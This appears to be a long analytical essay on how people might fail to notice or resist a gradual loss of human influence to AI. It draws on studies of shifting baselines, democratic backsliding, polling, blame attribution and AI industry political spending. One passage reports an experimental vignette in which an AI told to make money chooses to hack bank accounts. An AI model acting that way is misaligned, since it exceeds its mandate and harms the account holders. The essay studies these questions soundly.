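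Suppose a fisherman's catch falls from 100 tonnes a year to 40 over thirty years, and he never complains. He may not notice the decline, since it averages only 2 tonnes a year and good and bad seasons hide it. He may know that catches used to be larger but have lowered his standard, and now call 45 tonnes a good year. Or he may have disliked the decline all along but done nothing, because he can't restore the stock by himself.

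People often conflate these explanations when they tell the story of the frog that stays in slowly heating water until it boils, but each calls for a different remedy. Good records would help a fisherman who can't see the trend. They would help much less if he has seen it and thinks 45 tonnes is plenty, and not at all if he is already furious and needs other fishermen to join him.

### How quickly odd weather becomes ordinary

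Some of the best evidence on how fast people's sense of normal shifts comes from tweets about the weather. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) analysed 2.18 billion tweets sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They compared the number of tweets about weather in each county each week with local temperatures, measured against a fixed reference period of 1981 to 1990. They also measured the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather.

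People commented on the weather more when a cold time of year was unusually cold, or a hot and humid one unusually hot, but they lost interest when the same conditions kept returning. Once a county had been 3°C colder than its reference temperature at the same time of year for more than five years in a row, people no longer found the cold remarkable. Interest in hot weather seemed to fade even faster, though that estimate is less precise. Moore and colleagues infer that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, and give the most weight to the period two to four years back.

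People came to expect extreme temperatures but did not get used to the discomfort. The temperatures still made their tweets gloomier after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped remarking on them.

"Normal" can mean either usual or acceptable, and the tweets show a change only in what people thought usual. A tenant may come to expect that nobody at the housing office can explain why the software refused her application, and still resent the fifth refusal as much as the first. If so, someone could still organise tenants around that anger. But losing influence may not feel bad the way a freezing week does, and a tenant whose applications succeed has no bad mood to alert her to the loss.

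The study has limits even as a study of weather. It relies on tweets, and people can notice the weather but be too bored with it to tweet. Moore and colleagues also think storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to than ordinary temperatures.

In their model of the baseline, people respond to how fast the climate is warming rather than how far it has warmed. If temperatures rise at a steady rate, the gap people notice is the yearly rise multiplied by the average age of the memories they compare the weather with. Suppose the climate warms by 0.05°C a year and those memories are four years old on average. The weather then seems 0.2°C too warm, and it still does after eighty years, when the climate has warmed by 4°C. Moore and colleagues applied their estimates to projections for a century of high emissions and found that the average American would still experience about one year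 in four as cooler than expected.

### Did the lake freeze?

The way a slow change is shown also affects how large it seems. Grace Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, gave people records from a fictional town with warming winters. Some saw a graph of winter temperatures, while others saw only whether the town's lake had frozen each year. Both records reflected the same trend, but on a scale from 1 to 10, people rated the impact of climate change at about 6.6 after seeing the temperatures and 7.5 after seeing the lake record. Across experiments with 799 participants, the yes-or-no records raised ratings by 0.4 standard deviations. Follow-up experiments with 398 people suggested that such records make a gradual change look like a sudden break.

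The share of a city's decisions made by AI changes gradually, like the winter temperature. Whether the housing office could get through a week's applications with its AI software switched off is more like whether a lake freezes, because at some point the answer changes from yes to no. Residents might find that change more striking than a rise in AI's share of decisions from 64 to 66 per cent. However, it is harder to see than a frozen lake. Nobody knows whether an office can manage without its software until someone switches it off, and a busy office has good reason not to try.

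### A governor's six steps

Nobody chooses the weather or can vote against it, so *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding* (Yeung, 2025) offers a closer political test. In this January 2024 experiment, 4,234 American adults each read about a fictional governor of their own state who belonged to their party and shared their views on school funding, taxes, immigration and marijuana. Independents got a governor from a random party. The governor took six actions, three months apart in the story. After each one, participants said whether they would vote to remove the governor in a recall election.

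In three of the four groups, all six actions were transgressions against democracy. In an earlier survey, 1,568 people had rated how harmful each one was. The mildest was barring election officials from taking money from non-partisan charities that help run elections. The next four, in rising order of harm, were supervising police investigations of politicians, banning rallies by the other party's extremists, ruling by executive order when legislators refused to pass a law, and redrawing districts to win extra seats. The worst was a proposal to abolish the bipartisan election commission. One group saw the actions in rising order of severity, one in falling order and one in a mixed order. The fourth group read about a governor whose actions were controversial but democratic, such as vetoing a bill and delaying the budget.

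Yeung compared the groups using hazard ratios. A ratio of 1.37 for a group means that, among people who had not yet voted for a recall, its members were 37 per cent more likely to do so at any given step than members of the group with the democratic governor.

| Order of the transgressions | Hazard ratio | Never voted for a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rising severity | 1.37 | 18–19% |
| Mixed | 1.43 | 18–19% |
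| Falling severity | 1.81 | 18–19% |
| No transgressions | 1 (the comparison) | 40% |

When the governor began with the mildest act, 30 per cent of participants voted for a recall immediately, and another 16 per cent joined them after the next act. When the governor began with the worst act, 52 per cent voted for a recall immediately. Starting gently therefore delayed some recall votes, but the share of participants who never voted for a recall was almost the same in every order. The small difference between rising severity and the mixed order could easily be chance, although Yeung had predicted that rising severity would work best.

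Two imaginary voters show why this counts against a strong version of the shifting baseline. Suppose both rate the harm of the six acts at 50, 54, 57, 61, 64 and 68. The first voter adds up the harm and votes for a recall once the total passes 120, which happens after the third act if severity rises and after the second if it falls. The second voter compares each act only with the one before. If he lets the first act pass, he never objects in the rising order, because each later act is only 3 or 4 points worse than the last. Many of Yeung's participants let the first act pass and then objected to a later one, as the first voter does. Yeung also raises the possibility that a shocking first act puts people on guard against later ones.

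The figures may overstate how readily Americans would remove a real politician who undermines democracy, though. Even the democratic governor was removed by 60 per cent of participants at some point, so people seem to find it easy to remove a fictional governor. The transgressions raised that share by about 21 percentage points. Real politicians also have admirers and explain their actions, while Yeung's governor offered no excuses.

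### When backing down wins support

Yeung's results also bear on the tactic of attacking democratic institutions and then backing down, which Grillo and Prato (2021) modelled in *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*. In their model, a leader first decides whether to challenge democratic norms. Citizens then form their expectations, and the leader decides how far to go.

A citizen's direct payoff is *θ*(1 + *d*) − *d*, where *θ* is how much the citizen likes the direction of the leader's policies and *d* is how far the leader goes in challenging democratic norms, from 0 (no challenge) to a maximum of 1. The final −*d* is there because all citizens dislike attacks on democracy. Citizens then add the difference between the payoff they got and the payoff they expected, multiplied by how much that difference matters to them. They support the leader if the total is at least zero.

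Suppose a citizen mildly dislikes the leader's policies, with *θ* at −0.1, and cares as much about relief and disappointment as about the direct payoff. After the leader issues a challenge, she thinks the leader is equally likely to back down to a *d* of 0.2 or go all the way to 1. Her expected payoff is −0.76.

| What the leader does | Direct payoff | Relief or disappointment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
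| Never challenges the norms | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Challenges them, then backs down | −0.32 | +0.44 | +0.12 |
| Challenges them, then goes all the way | −1.20 | −0.44 | −1.64 |

She would have opposed a leader who left democracy alone, but she supports one who threatened it and then damaged it only slightly (*d* = 0.2).

Grillo and Prato's example is Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister in 2018 and 2019. He clashed with President Sergio Mattarella over a candidate for finance minister who had drawn up a plan for leaving the euro. Someone less controversial eventually got the job. Salvini's approval rating rose by nine points during the clash, although Mattarella remained more popular. The rise could have had other causes, such as Salvini's stance on immigration.

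In Yeung's experiment, by contrast, the falling order, from most to least severe, was the worst one for the governor. Many participants had voted for a recall before the milder acts could make the governor look better by comparison. But the experiment is only a partial test of the theory, because the governor never backed down. A governor who proposes to abolish the election commission and then redraws the districts gives voters little reason for relief. The results do suggest that making an extreme threat and then retreating is risky for a leader whom voters can remove before the retreat.

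Grillo and Prato's baseline also differs in kind from Pauly's. Pauly's scientists compared the present with a past they remembered, whereas the citizens in Grillo and Prato's model compare it with a future they feared, and that baseline can change within days.

### What the participants didn't have to notice

Every participant who read about the transgressions saw a list of acts by a named governor and, directly after each act, answered a question about removing the governor. Participants read in one sitting about events that would have taken more than a year, with no ordinary months in between. They didn't have to remember the first act, connect it with the sixth, or work out that a dull change to election funding was worth their attention.

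The experiment therefore shows that people can add up a series of losses when someone has already listed them. A comparable test for gradual disempowerment would be much harder to write. Residents might read that the housing office bought ranking software, left a caseworker's post empty, stopped training new staff and began to send out refusals without reasons. Researchers could ask after each step whether residents objected, but they couldn't easily ask whom residents wanted to remove. How people assign responsibility in such cases is a separate question. A fairer test would also hide the four steps among forty pieces of unrelated local news, spread over several years.

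### Americans have noticed AI

If people simply got used to AI, they should have become calmer as it spread. In the United States they have become more worried. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that used random samples and asked about AI in different ways. In all five, negative views outnumbered positive ones. In the 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, 52 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. That is more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. (Pew's 2021 question spoke of "artificial intelligence computer programs" and included a short definition, so the two figures are not perfectly comparable.)

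Opinion about the pace of AI is just as lopsided. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's polling institute. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans thought it was too fast, and about eight in ten adults wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority.

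The generational form of the shifting baseline also fits the evidence poorly. It predicts that young adults will mind AI least, because they have spent less of their lives without it. But *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) finds that they are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) finds that their concern is growing. These findings don't fully test Pauly's idea, since today's twenty-five-year-olds can easily remember school without chatbots. A fuller test would have to wait until today's five-year-olds, who won't have such memories, grow up.

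Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries in a Gallup study, more adults felt positive about AI than negative. But familiarity with AI doesn't seem to calm people. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in rich countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future. Wealth could explain this as well as use could, since people in rich countries may feel they have more to lose.

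### Too fast to get used to?

People may be worried partly because their sense of what is normal hasn't had time to change. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of results. Todd had expected faster progress than most forecasters, but still predicted that AI would score only 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 per cent by September. The general public and forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics underestimated progress the most.

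The arithmetic from the weather study suggests why speed might matter. Suppose people compare AI's share of official decisions with what they remember from four years earlier, on average. If the share rises by 1 percentage point a year, it always seems 4 points too high. If it rises by 10 points a year, it seems 40 points too high. Handing over most of a country's decisions within a decade might alarm its citizens, while the same handover spread over a century might hardly trouble them. The four-year figure comes from the weather study, and nobody knows the right figure for AI. People who use a new tool every day may adjust within months.

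But people may lose influence more slowly than AI research advances. Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, which is what most forecasters expected. By the end of 2025, people used AI for about 5.7 per cent of work tasks, which was more than the 4 per cent most forecasters had predicted but a far smaller advance than the one in mathematics. Someone who reads about a new mathematical breakthrough every month may see almost no change at the local tax office. The changes that matter most for gradual disempowerment may be slow enough for people to get used to them.

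Fear of something worse could even make a gradual loss easier to accept. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll that Roser cites, 73 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. If they spend ten years expecting a catastrophe and it doesn't come, they may feel much like the relieved citizen in Grillo and Prato's model, and barely mind that the housing office no longer employs anyone who can overrule the software. That could happen even if nobody set out to frighten them. This is speculation, but it is a reason not to assume that fear of AI protects against a gradual loss.

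### Worried about what?

People can worry about AI without noticing that they have lost influence. A woman who tells a pollster that she is more concerned than excited about AI may be thinking of her job, fake videos of her children or the end of the world, and have no opinion on whether her city council still understands its own budget. Most of the poll questions are also about the future, so her answers could show that she is very worried about what AI will do even if she doesn't know what her council has already handed over to it.

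In a May 2026 poll of American adults, reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), 55 per cent were not confident that other people would keep their ability to think critically, and 15 per cent were confident. Among people who used chatbots, 39 per cent said they were becoming too dependent on them for answers. These users had noticed a loss in themselves and could describe it. But they can decide to stop relying on a chatbot, whereas residents can't opt out of their city's software.

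Pollsters can also ask about power directly. St. Aubin (2026), in *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much*, reports that about seven in ten Americans think social media companies have too much power in politics. Pollsters studying AI could similarly ask respondents whether people like them have more or less say over a government office than five years ago. But the answers would show how much influence people believe they have, which may differ from how much they actually have.

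Questions about particular uses of AI may be more revealing, because they record a standard that researchers can check again later. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found that Americans accept AI for many medical and administrative tasks but mostly want a person to review its work. Of the tasks surveyed, they were least willing to let AI decide health insurance claims, with or without human review. Sixty per cent were uncomfortable with AI being involved in things like diagnosis and treatment, and 30 per cent were comfortable.

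If Pew asks the same questions in 2036 and most people no longer want a human reviewer, their standard will have changed, but that wouldn't prove they had made a mistake. Passengers were once nervous about lifts without an attendant, and they were right to stop worrying. To judge the change, researchers would need to know whether people had stopped wanting a reviewer because the software had proved reliable or because they had forgotten what a reviewer was for.

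For now, many Americans seem to object to AI but keep using it, like the fisherman who objects and carries on. Rainie and Anderson found that 65 per cent had used a chatbot or similar system in the past week, up from 52 per cent in early 2025, while 64 per cent thought AI would undermine people's sense of purpose. They may keep using it partly because it is useful and partly because they see nobody who would act on their objections. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent of adults said neither party could be trusted to handle AI well, far more than trusted either one over the other.

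## Whom do people blame when a harm has no single author?

Americans who dislike AI but keep using it may also be unsure whom to hold responsible. People who march against a president know whose decision they oppose. A tenant whose city has slowly handed its housing decisions to software could blame the mayor, the software company, the last caseworker or nobody, and she has to decide whom to blame before she can demand anything.

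### What blame requires

Suppose a flood ruins a farmer's crop. If heavy rain caused it, she has nobody to be angry with. If the operator of an upstream dam caused it by opening the gates, she may blame the operator, but probably not if the dam would otherwise have burst. If the operator has since gone bankrupt, she won't get any money from them, even if she blames them.

Blaming an actor for a harm means judging that the actor caused it and must answer for it. For example, a farmer will act on such a judgement about a flood only if she thinks somebody caused it, could have acted differently and can still be held to account.

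People often fight over who is to blame for a harm. In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone sorted explanations of social problems by whether someone acted deliberately and whether anyone intended the result.

| Causal story | Did someone act deliberately? | Did anyone intend the result? | How an unemployed graduate might tell it |
|---|---|---|---|
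| Accidental | No | No | The economy happens to be slow this year |
| Mechanical | No, a machine or a person under orders did it | Yes | Screening software rejected me, as the firm had set it up to do |
| Inadvertent | Yes | No | Firms bought AI to save time and didn't notice that they had stopped training beginners |
| Intentional | Yes | Yes | Firms bought AI so that they wouldn't have to hire people like me |

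Campaigners usually try to present a harm as intentional, while the people they accuse prefer to call it an accident. Stone thought that complex explanations, in which a whole system causes the harm, were of little use in politics because they offer no single culprit and no obvious place to intervene. The argument for gradual disempowerment is an explanation of this kind, so it is hard to campaign on, though it may well be right.

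To assign blame, voters also need to know who is in charge. G. Bingham Powell and Guy Whitten compared 102 elections in 19 industrialised democracies between 1969 and 1988. Economic conditions affected the government's vote more where one party clearly controlled policy than where coalition partners or a second chamber shared control. Political scientists use the term "clarity of responsibility" for how easily voters can tell who controls policy.

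Executive aggrandizement tends to make responsibility clearer, because a president who controls the courts, the legislature and the election board can't plausibly blame anyone else at home, though he can still blame foreigners. Delegating decisions to AI tends to blur responsibility. When a city's software turns down a tenant, the city can blame the vendor, the vendor can blame the company that built the underlying model, and all of them can blame the clerk who approved the refusal.

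### Russia's unpaid wages

In the 1990s, millions of Russians went to work and didn't get paid. At the peak of the crisis, employers owed about $10 billion in wages and payment delays affected roughly 70 per cent of the workforce, according to *Protest and the Politics of Blame* (Javeline 2003). Yet protest was rather limited.

Part of the trouble was that too many parties could be blamed. Javeline considers the central government, regional and local authorities, enterprises and their managers. A miner who asked for his wages might hear from the mine's director that the power station hadn't paid for its coal. The station's managers could say that an army base hadn't paid for its electricity, the base's officers could say that the ministry hadn't sent their budget, and ministry officials could complain that the mine hadn't paid its taxes.

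A companion article, *The Role of Blame in Collective Action* (Javeline 2003), used a nationwide survey of 2,026 Russian adults from 1998, at the height of the crisis. People who blamed specific culprits, or named specific people who could solve the problem, protested more than people who didn't. Organisers' efforts to bring people out made more difference among those who had no clear culprit in mind, perhaps because the organisers could supply one.

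A single survey can't show whether people knew whom to blame before they protested, and some may have learned it at the protest itself. Russians also had other reasons not to protest, such as weak unions and the fear of losing even an unpaid job.

Still, the case is a good test because unpaid wages met most of the conditions for triggering collective action. People knew that others weren't getting paid either, each missed payday had a date, and hardly anyone disputed that employers should pay their workers. But people didn't agree on who was responsible. If such an obvious loss led so few of them to act together, a slow loss of influence will probably lead fewer to do so.

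### Blaming foreigners for machines

People who can't identify the cause of a harm may also blame the wrong one. Nicole Wu's 2022 study of American workers, cited in *The source of economic shocks matters for their political outcomes* (Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc, 2025), matched about 2,650 people's descriptions of their jobs with estimates of how easily computers could take over each occupation. Workers at higher risk were more likely to want tighter limits on immigration and to oppose free trade agreements, even after Wu controlled for education, income, party and attitudes to other ethnic groups. The pattern also held among teachers, firefighters, restaurant servers and others who face hardly any competition from imports. In the same survey, conducted in 2016, only three of 3,650 answers to an open question about the country's most important problem mentioned automation or technology.

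Wu thinks foreigners are an easier target for several reasons. A factory that moves abroad leaves an empty building for journalists to photograph, while a firm can automate one task at a time without anyone outside noticing. A politician can promise a tariff or a wall. And most people like technology, so few would give up cash machines to bring back bank tellers. The survey results are correlations, and the workers at risk could differ from others in ways the survey missed. But self-interest alone can't easily explain the results, since a firefighter has little to fear from a free trade agreement.

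People don't seem to change their views on trade and immigration when they see evidence that automation is the bigger threat to jobs. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports this result from three studies by the political scientist Baobao Zhang.

However, people don't see automation as beyond anyone's control either. Baccini and colleagues asked about 3,500 Americans to imagine that a local company was laying off 1,000 employees because it was moving abroad, replacing workers with new technology, or going bankrupt. Compared with the bankruptcy group, people who read about technology were 9 percentage points more likely to say that political leaders should prevent such layoffs. For the move abroad, the difference was 14 points. The survey ended in January 2022, so Americans already saw automation as something politicians could stop before most people had used a chatbot. But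 the scenario described a single event with an identifiable company, 1,000 victims and a stated cause.

### The person nearest the machine

When an automated system fails, people often blame whoever was operating it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. By absorbing the blame, the operator protects the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

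Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and the operators had made the accident worse. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators had to judge the level from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running.

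In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation. She had been looking at her phone, so she wasn't simply a scapegoat, but Uber had designed a job that required staying alert while doing almost nothing.

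Blaming the operator could worsen a gradual loss of human influence, because it suggests that the system would work better without people. Elish quotes a journalist who said, twenty years after the Three Mile Island accident, that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left it alone. If patients blame a hurried clinician for approving software's wrongful denial of treatment, officials may conclude that the software needs less human interference, when the clinician needed more time.

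Recent experiments suggest that people also blame the AI itself. In Carro and Lagnado (2026), *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, British and American participants read about a user who told an AI to make money, which the AI chose to do by hacking into bank accounts. In the first experiment, they rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45 on a scale from 0 to 100. In a later experiment, where the user had ordered the hacking, the ratings were 47 for the AI and 87 for the user. People therefore seem to blame AI more when it has more freedom to choose how to do a job, and companies are now giving it that freedom. When the story also included a developer who had skipped the security tests, participants blamed the user less but the AI about as much as before.

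An AI can't pay damages, so courts have to assign its share of the fault to another party. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American mock jurors to divide the fault for harms such as a leaked manuscript or deleted business data. About 36 per cent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI isn't a legal person and asked the jurors to divide the fault again without it.

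One juror first assigned 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the company that deployed the AI, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. When the AI could not be assigned fault, the juror gave the victim 25 per cent, the company 30 and the user 45. The company's share fell, even though none of the fault could now go to its own product. In a court that reduces damages by the victim's share of the fault, this change would cost the victim $15,000 on a loss of $100,000.

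Most jurors were less drastic. In 73 per cent of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, the juror shifted at least some of that blame to the victim or the user. Much of this was arithmetic, since a juror who increases everyone else's share in proportion also gives the victim more. But in 27 per cent of the cases, the victim or user received more than a proportional increase. The victims of a slow loss of influence might likewise blame themselves, for instance for not having learned to use AI well enough. However, all these experiments began with a definite harm and gave jurors a list of people to choose from.

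### Jobs that nobody offered

Some harms in the labour market are much harder to blame on anyone. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies employment, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated how many white-collar jobs the United States would have if growth had followed its 2005–2019 trend. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate of about 33.4 million, compared with an actual total of 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the 1.5 million gap mainly to people employers never hired.

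If a factory closes and a thousand people lose their jobs at once, they know who dismissed them, and they know each other. It is harder to identify who has been harmed when the losses are spread across many firms. Suppose a thousand firms each used to hire five trainees a year from a pool of 20,000 graduates, and AI allows each firm to manage with four. The number of disappointed graduates rises from 15,000 to 16,000, but nobody can tell which thousand would have been hired the year before. If firms choose at random, each disappointed graduate has a one in sixteen chance of being one of them. With those odds, she would struggle to convince a court that she lost a job because of AI.

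In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon describes the missing jobs as roles that firms never opened or never refilled after someone left. A worker who misses out on one has no employer to picket when every firm hired people that year and none dismissed anyone. She also has no date to point to, because a manager decides not to hire this quarter and then decides the same next quarter. The people who miss out may never meet, and many will reasonably assume that a better candidate got the job.

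Even the estimated size of the loss depends on the choice of trend. A group of white-collar industries grew 1.9 per cent a year from 2015 to 2019. Levanon extends that trend and finds about 3 million missing jobs. The two estimates cover different sets of jobs and use different years, so both could be sound. But a campaigner who wants to say how many people have suffered must first defend a choice of trend.

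### Is AI the cause?

The evidence that AI caused the missing jobs is mixed. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely was 3 to 8 per cent below its average, while in the wider economy it hardly changed. This is what one would expect if AI were doing beginners' work, but the researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

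Remote work is another possible cause of the fall in junior hiring. The occupations most exposed to AI are often the ones that moved furthest towards working from home, and new employees are harder to train remotely. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* (2026) reports that when researchers considered both factors together, remote work still predicted the fall and the effect of AI largely disappeared. Fortune (2026) reports that the consultancy PwC found headcount growing faster at companies that use AI heavily than at those least exposed to it. This is weaker evidence against AI as the cause, because those companies could be hiring experienced people instead of beginners, and successful companies may be quicker to adopt AI.

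In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, the Economic Policy Institute blames slow wage growth mostly on deliberate policies that gave employers too much power. It regards talk of AI as a distraction from those policies.

An unemployed graduate can therefore blame the central bank, the pandemic, working from home, her government or AI. She has more candidates than the Russian miner had, and she doesn't know whether anyone owes her a job. More data may settle how much each factor contributed on average, but she still won't know why a particular firm didn't advertise a job.

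### How campaigners find a culprit

Some movements have found a culprit for a harm with millions of small causes. American smokers began suing cigarette companies in 1954, and for about forty years the companies paid them almost nothing, partly because juries thought smokers had chosen the risk. In 1994 Mississippi sued to recover what it had spent treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Taxpayers hadn't chosen to smoke, so the companies lost their best defence. Leaked documents also showed that one company had known for decades that nicotine was addictive. In 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook summary of Stone's scheme, now gives cigarette manufacturers as an example of intentional harm.

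Climate campaigners had a harder task because almost everyone burns fuel. In 2012 the writer Bill McKibben argued that the movement needed an enemy and proposed the fossil fuel industry. Two years later the researcher Richard Heede traced 63 per cent of industrial emissions of carbon dioxide and methane since 1751 to 90 producers. He could do this because he counted emissions against the company that extracted the fuel and not the driver who burned it. Campaigners could use the same method for AI. If they counted every decision that a model makes in somebody's office against the company that built the model, a handful of companies would account for most of the decisions. (Whether those companies deserve the blame is a separate question.)

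Having a culprit to blame doesn't guarantee that a campaign will succeed. Global fossil fuel emissions were still rising in 2025, after more than a decade of campaigns against oil companies.

Opponents of AI have also begun to single out particular organizations. Some relatives of people who came to harm have sued chatbot companies. In early 2026, AI workers publicly opposed the US Department of War's demands on Anthropic. After the Medicare breach, several Australian experts wanted OpenAI taken to court.

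The most visible local campaigns are against data centres, which house the computers that AI runs on. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a huge data centre after residents packed public meetings to complain about how much water and electricity it would use. That December more than 230 environmental groups asked Congress to halt the construction of new ones. A data centre is easy to campaign against because it has an address, an owner and a planning vote on a known date. But residents mostly object to noise, water and electricity bills, and Tucson's council could reject a data centre and still buy software that runs in one in another state.

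The lack of an obvious culprit could therefore be temporary. Researchers firmly linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, 48 years before the 1998 tobacco settlement, and chatbots have been popular only since late 2022. Campaigners may not need leaked documents to show that AI companies knew the risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

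People will probably soon blame someone for lost jobs, whether or not they blame the right party. They are less likely to do so for lost influence, which is harder to notice. A smoker with lung cancer gets a diagnosis, and an unemployed graduate knows she is unemployed. But a resident whose council no longer understands its own budget may see nothing to complain about until the council makes a serious mistake, and the council will then look like the culprit.

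### When the blame goes to the wrong place

People who blame the wrong cause are likely to ask for the wrong remedy. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) found that Americans gave more weight to redistribution when domestic automation had caused job losses, and much more weight to tariffs when globalisation had. A worker who has lost work to software but blames imports may therefore get a tariff, which raises the prices she pays and leaves the software in place.

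People can also blame governments when the responsibility lies elsewhere. Brutger and Guisinger (2021), in *Framing Layoffs*, showed almost 6,000 Americans and Canadians different media accounts of factory closures by General Motors. Participants readily shifted blame from the company to the government. The accounts changed participants' support for trade policy but not for unemployment benefits or retraining, which would have helped the workers whatever caused the closures.

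Automation could increase support for would-be aggrandizers if the workers it threatens mistakenly blame foreigners, as Wu's findings suggest they do. Baccini and colleagues also asked people which kind of leader would best prevent the layoffs they had read about. Those who had read about a company moving abroad were about 5 per cent more favourable to leaders who ignore rules, use force or set one part of the country against another. Reading about layoffs due to technology had no such effect.

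Nobody has tested that whole chain. But Baccini's participants learned the cause of the layoffs at the start, while many of Zhang's already had firm views on trade and immigration when they heard about automation. A correct explanation may do much more good if people hear it before they blame someone else.

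## Do AI companies act as aggrandizers?

People who want someone to blame for their lost influence will probably look first at the companies that build AI. Only a few companies make the most capable systems, their chief executives are famous, and some of them put a lot of money into politics. If these companies weaken the checks on their power, as Erdoğan and Chávez did, then gradual disempowerment does have aggrandizers, and research on backsliding applies to it much more directly.

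### Four criteria

The leaders in Bermeo's cases suggest four criteria for an aggrandizer:

1. The actor has power over other people.
2. The actor removes or weakens a check on that power.
3. The actor gains from the removal.
4. The actor means to remove the check.

Chávez met all four conditions when his legislative majority packed the Supreme Court. By contrast, a baker who gets a parking rule repealed acts on purpose and gains from it, but she had no power over others for the rule to restrain. A president gains when the newspaper most critical of him goes bankrupt, but he did nothing to remove that check.

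"AI companies" can mean developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, firms that use AI to automate their own work, or the investors who pay for both. One company can play several roles. Google, for example, builds AI, uses it in its own offices and owns part of Anthropic. (Governments can also use AI to escape checks, but they hold public office and are easier to classify.)

### Spending against regulation

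Some developers and investors have spent heavily to prevent regulation. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, is a super PAC, an American political committee that can spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. One of its affiliates supports Democrats and another supports Republicans. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of Molly White's tracker of technology money in politics, lists the super PAC's main donors. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them. By late November 2026, the super PAC and its affiliates had raised about $81 million and spent $37 million in 50 races.

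In April, the network announced a higher total of more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That figure includes affiliated groups, one of which doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders can't easily check it.

The super PAC network Leading the Future wants Congress to pass a single set of AI rules that would override stricter state laws. In 2025, supporters of this idea tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years without passing any federal rules in their place, which would have removed a check on AI companies. The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1. A national law as strict as the state laws would keep that check but move it to the federal government. However, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network wants light regulation, so the federal check would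 probably be weaker.

The network's biggest target was Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. The network spent about $8 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a seat in Congress, and he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the network didn't get a clear opponent of regulation.

But other politicians could see what had happened to Bores. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes punishing lawmakers who push for state AI rules as one of the super PACs' aims. Like the court in the three-player model, a state senator considering an AI bill has to weigh the burden of acting. If she expects the bill to bring an $8 million campaign against her, she may drop it, and election records won't show that she did.

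The November elections went badly for the industry. AI super PACs on both sides of the argument had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. This was about 2 per cent of the $3.69 billion that outside groups spent on all the races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026). The most that Leading the Future spent on a competitive general-election race was about $5 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that most of the money the AI and cryptocurrency industries together spent on competitive races backed losing candidates.

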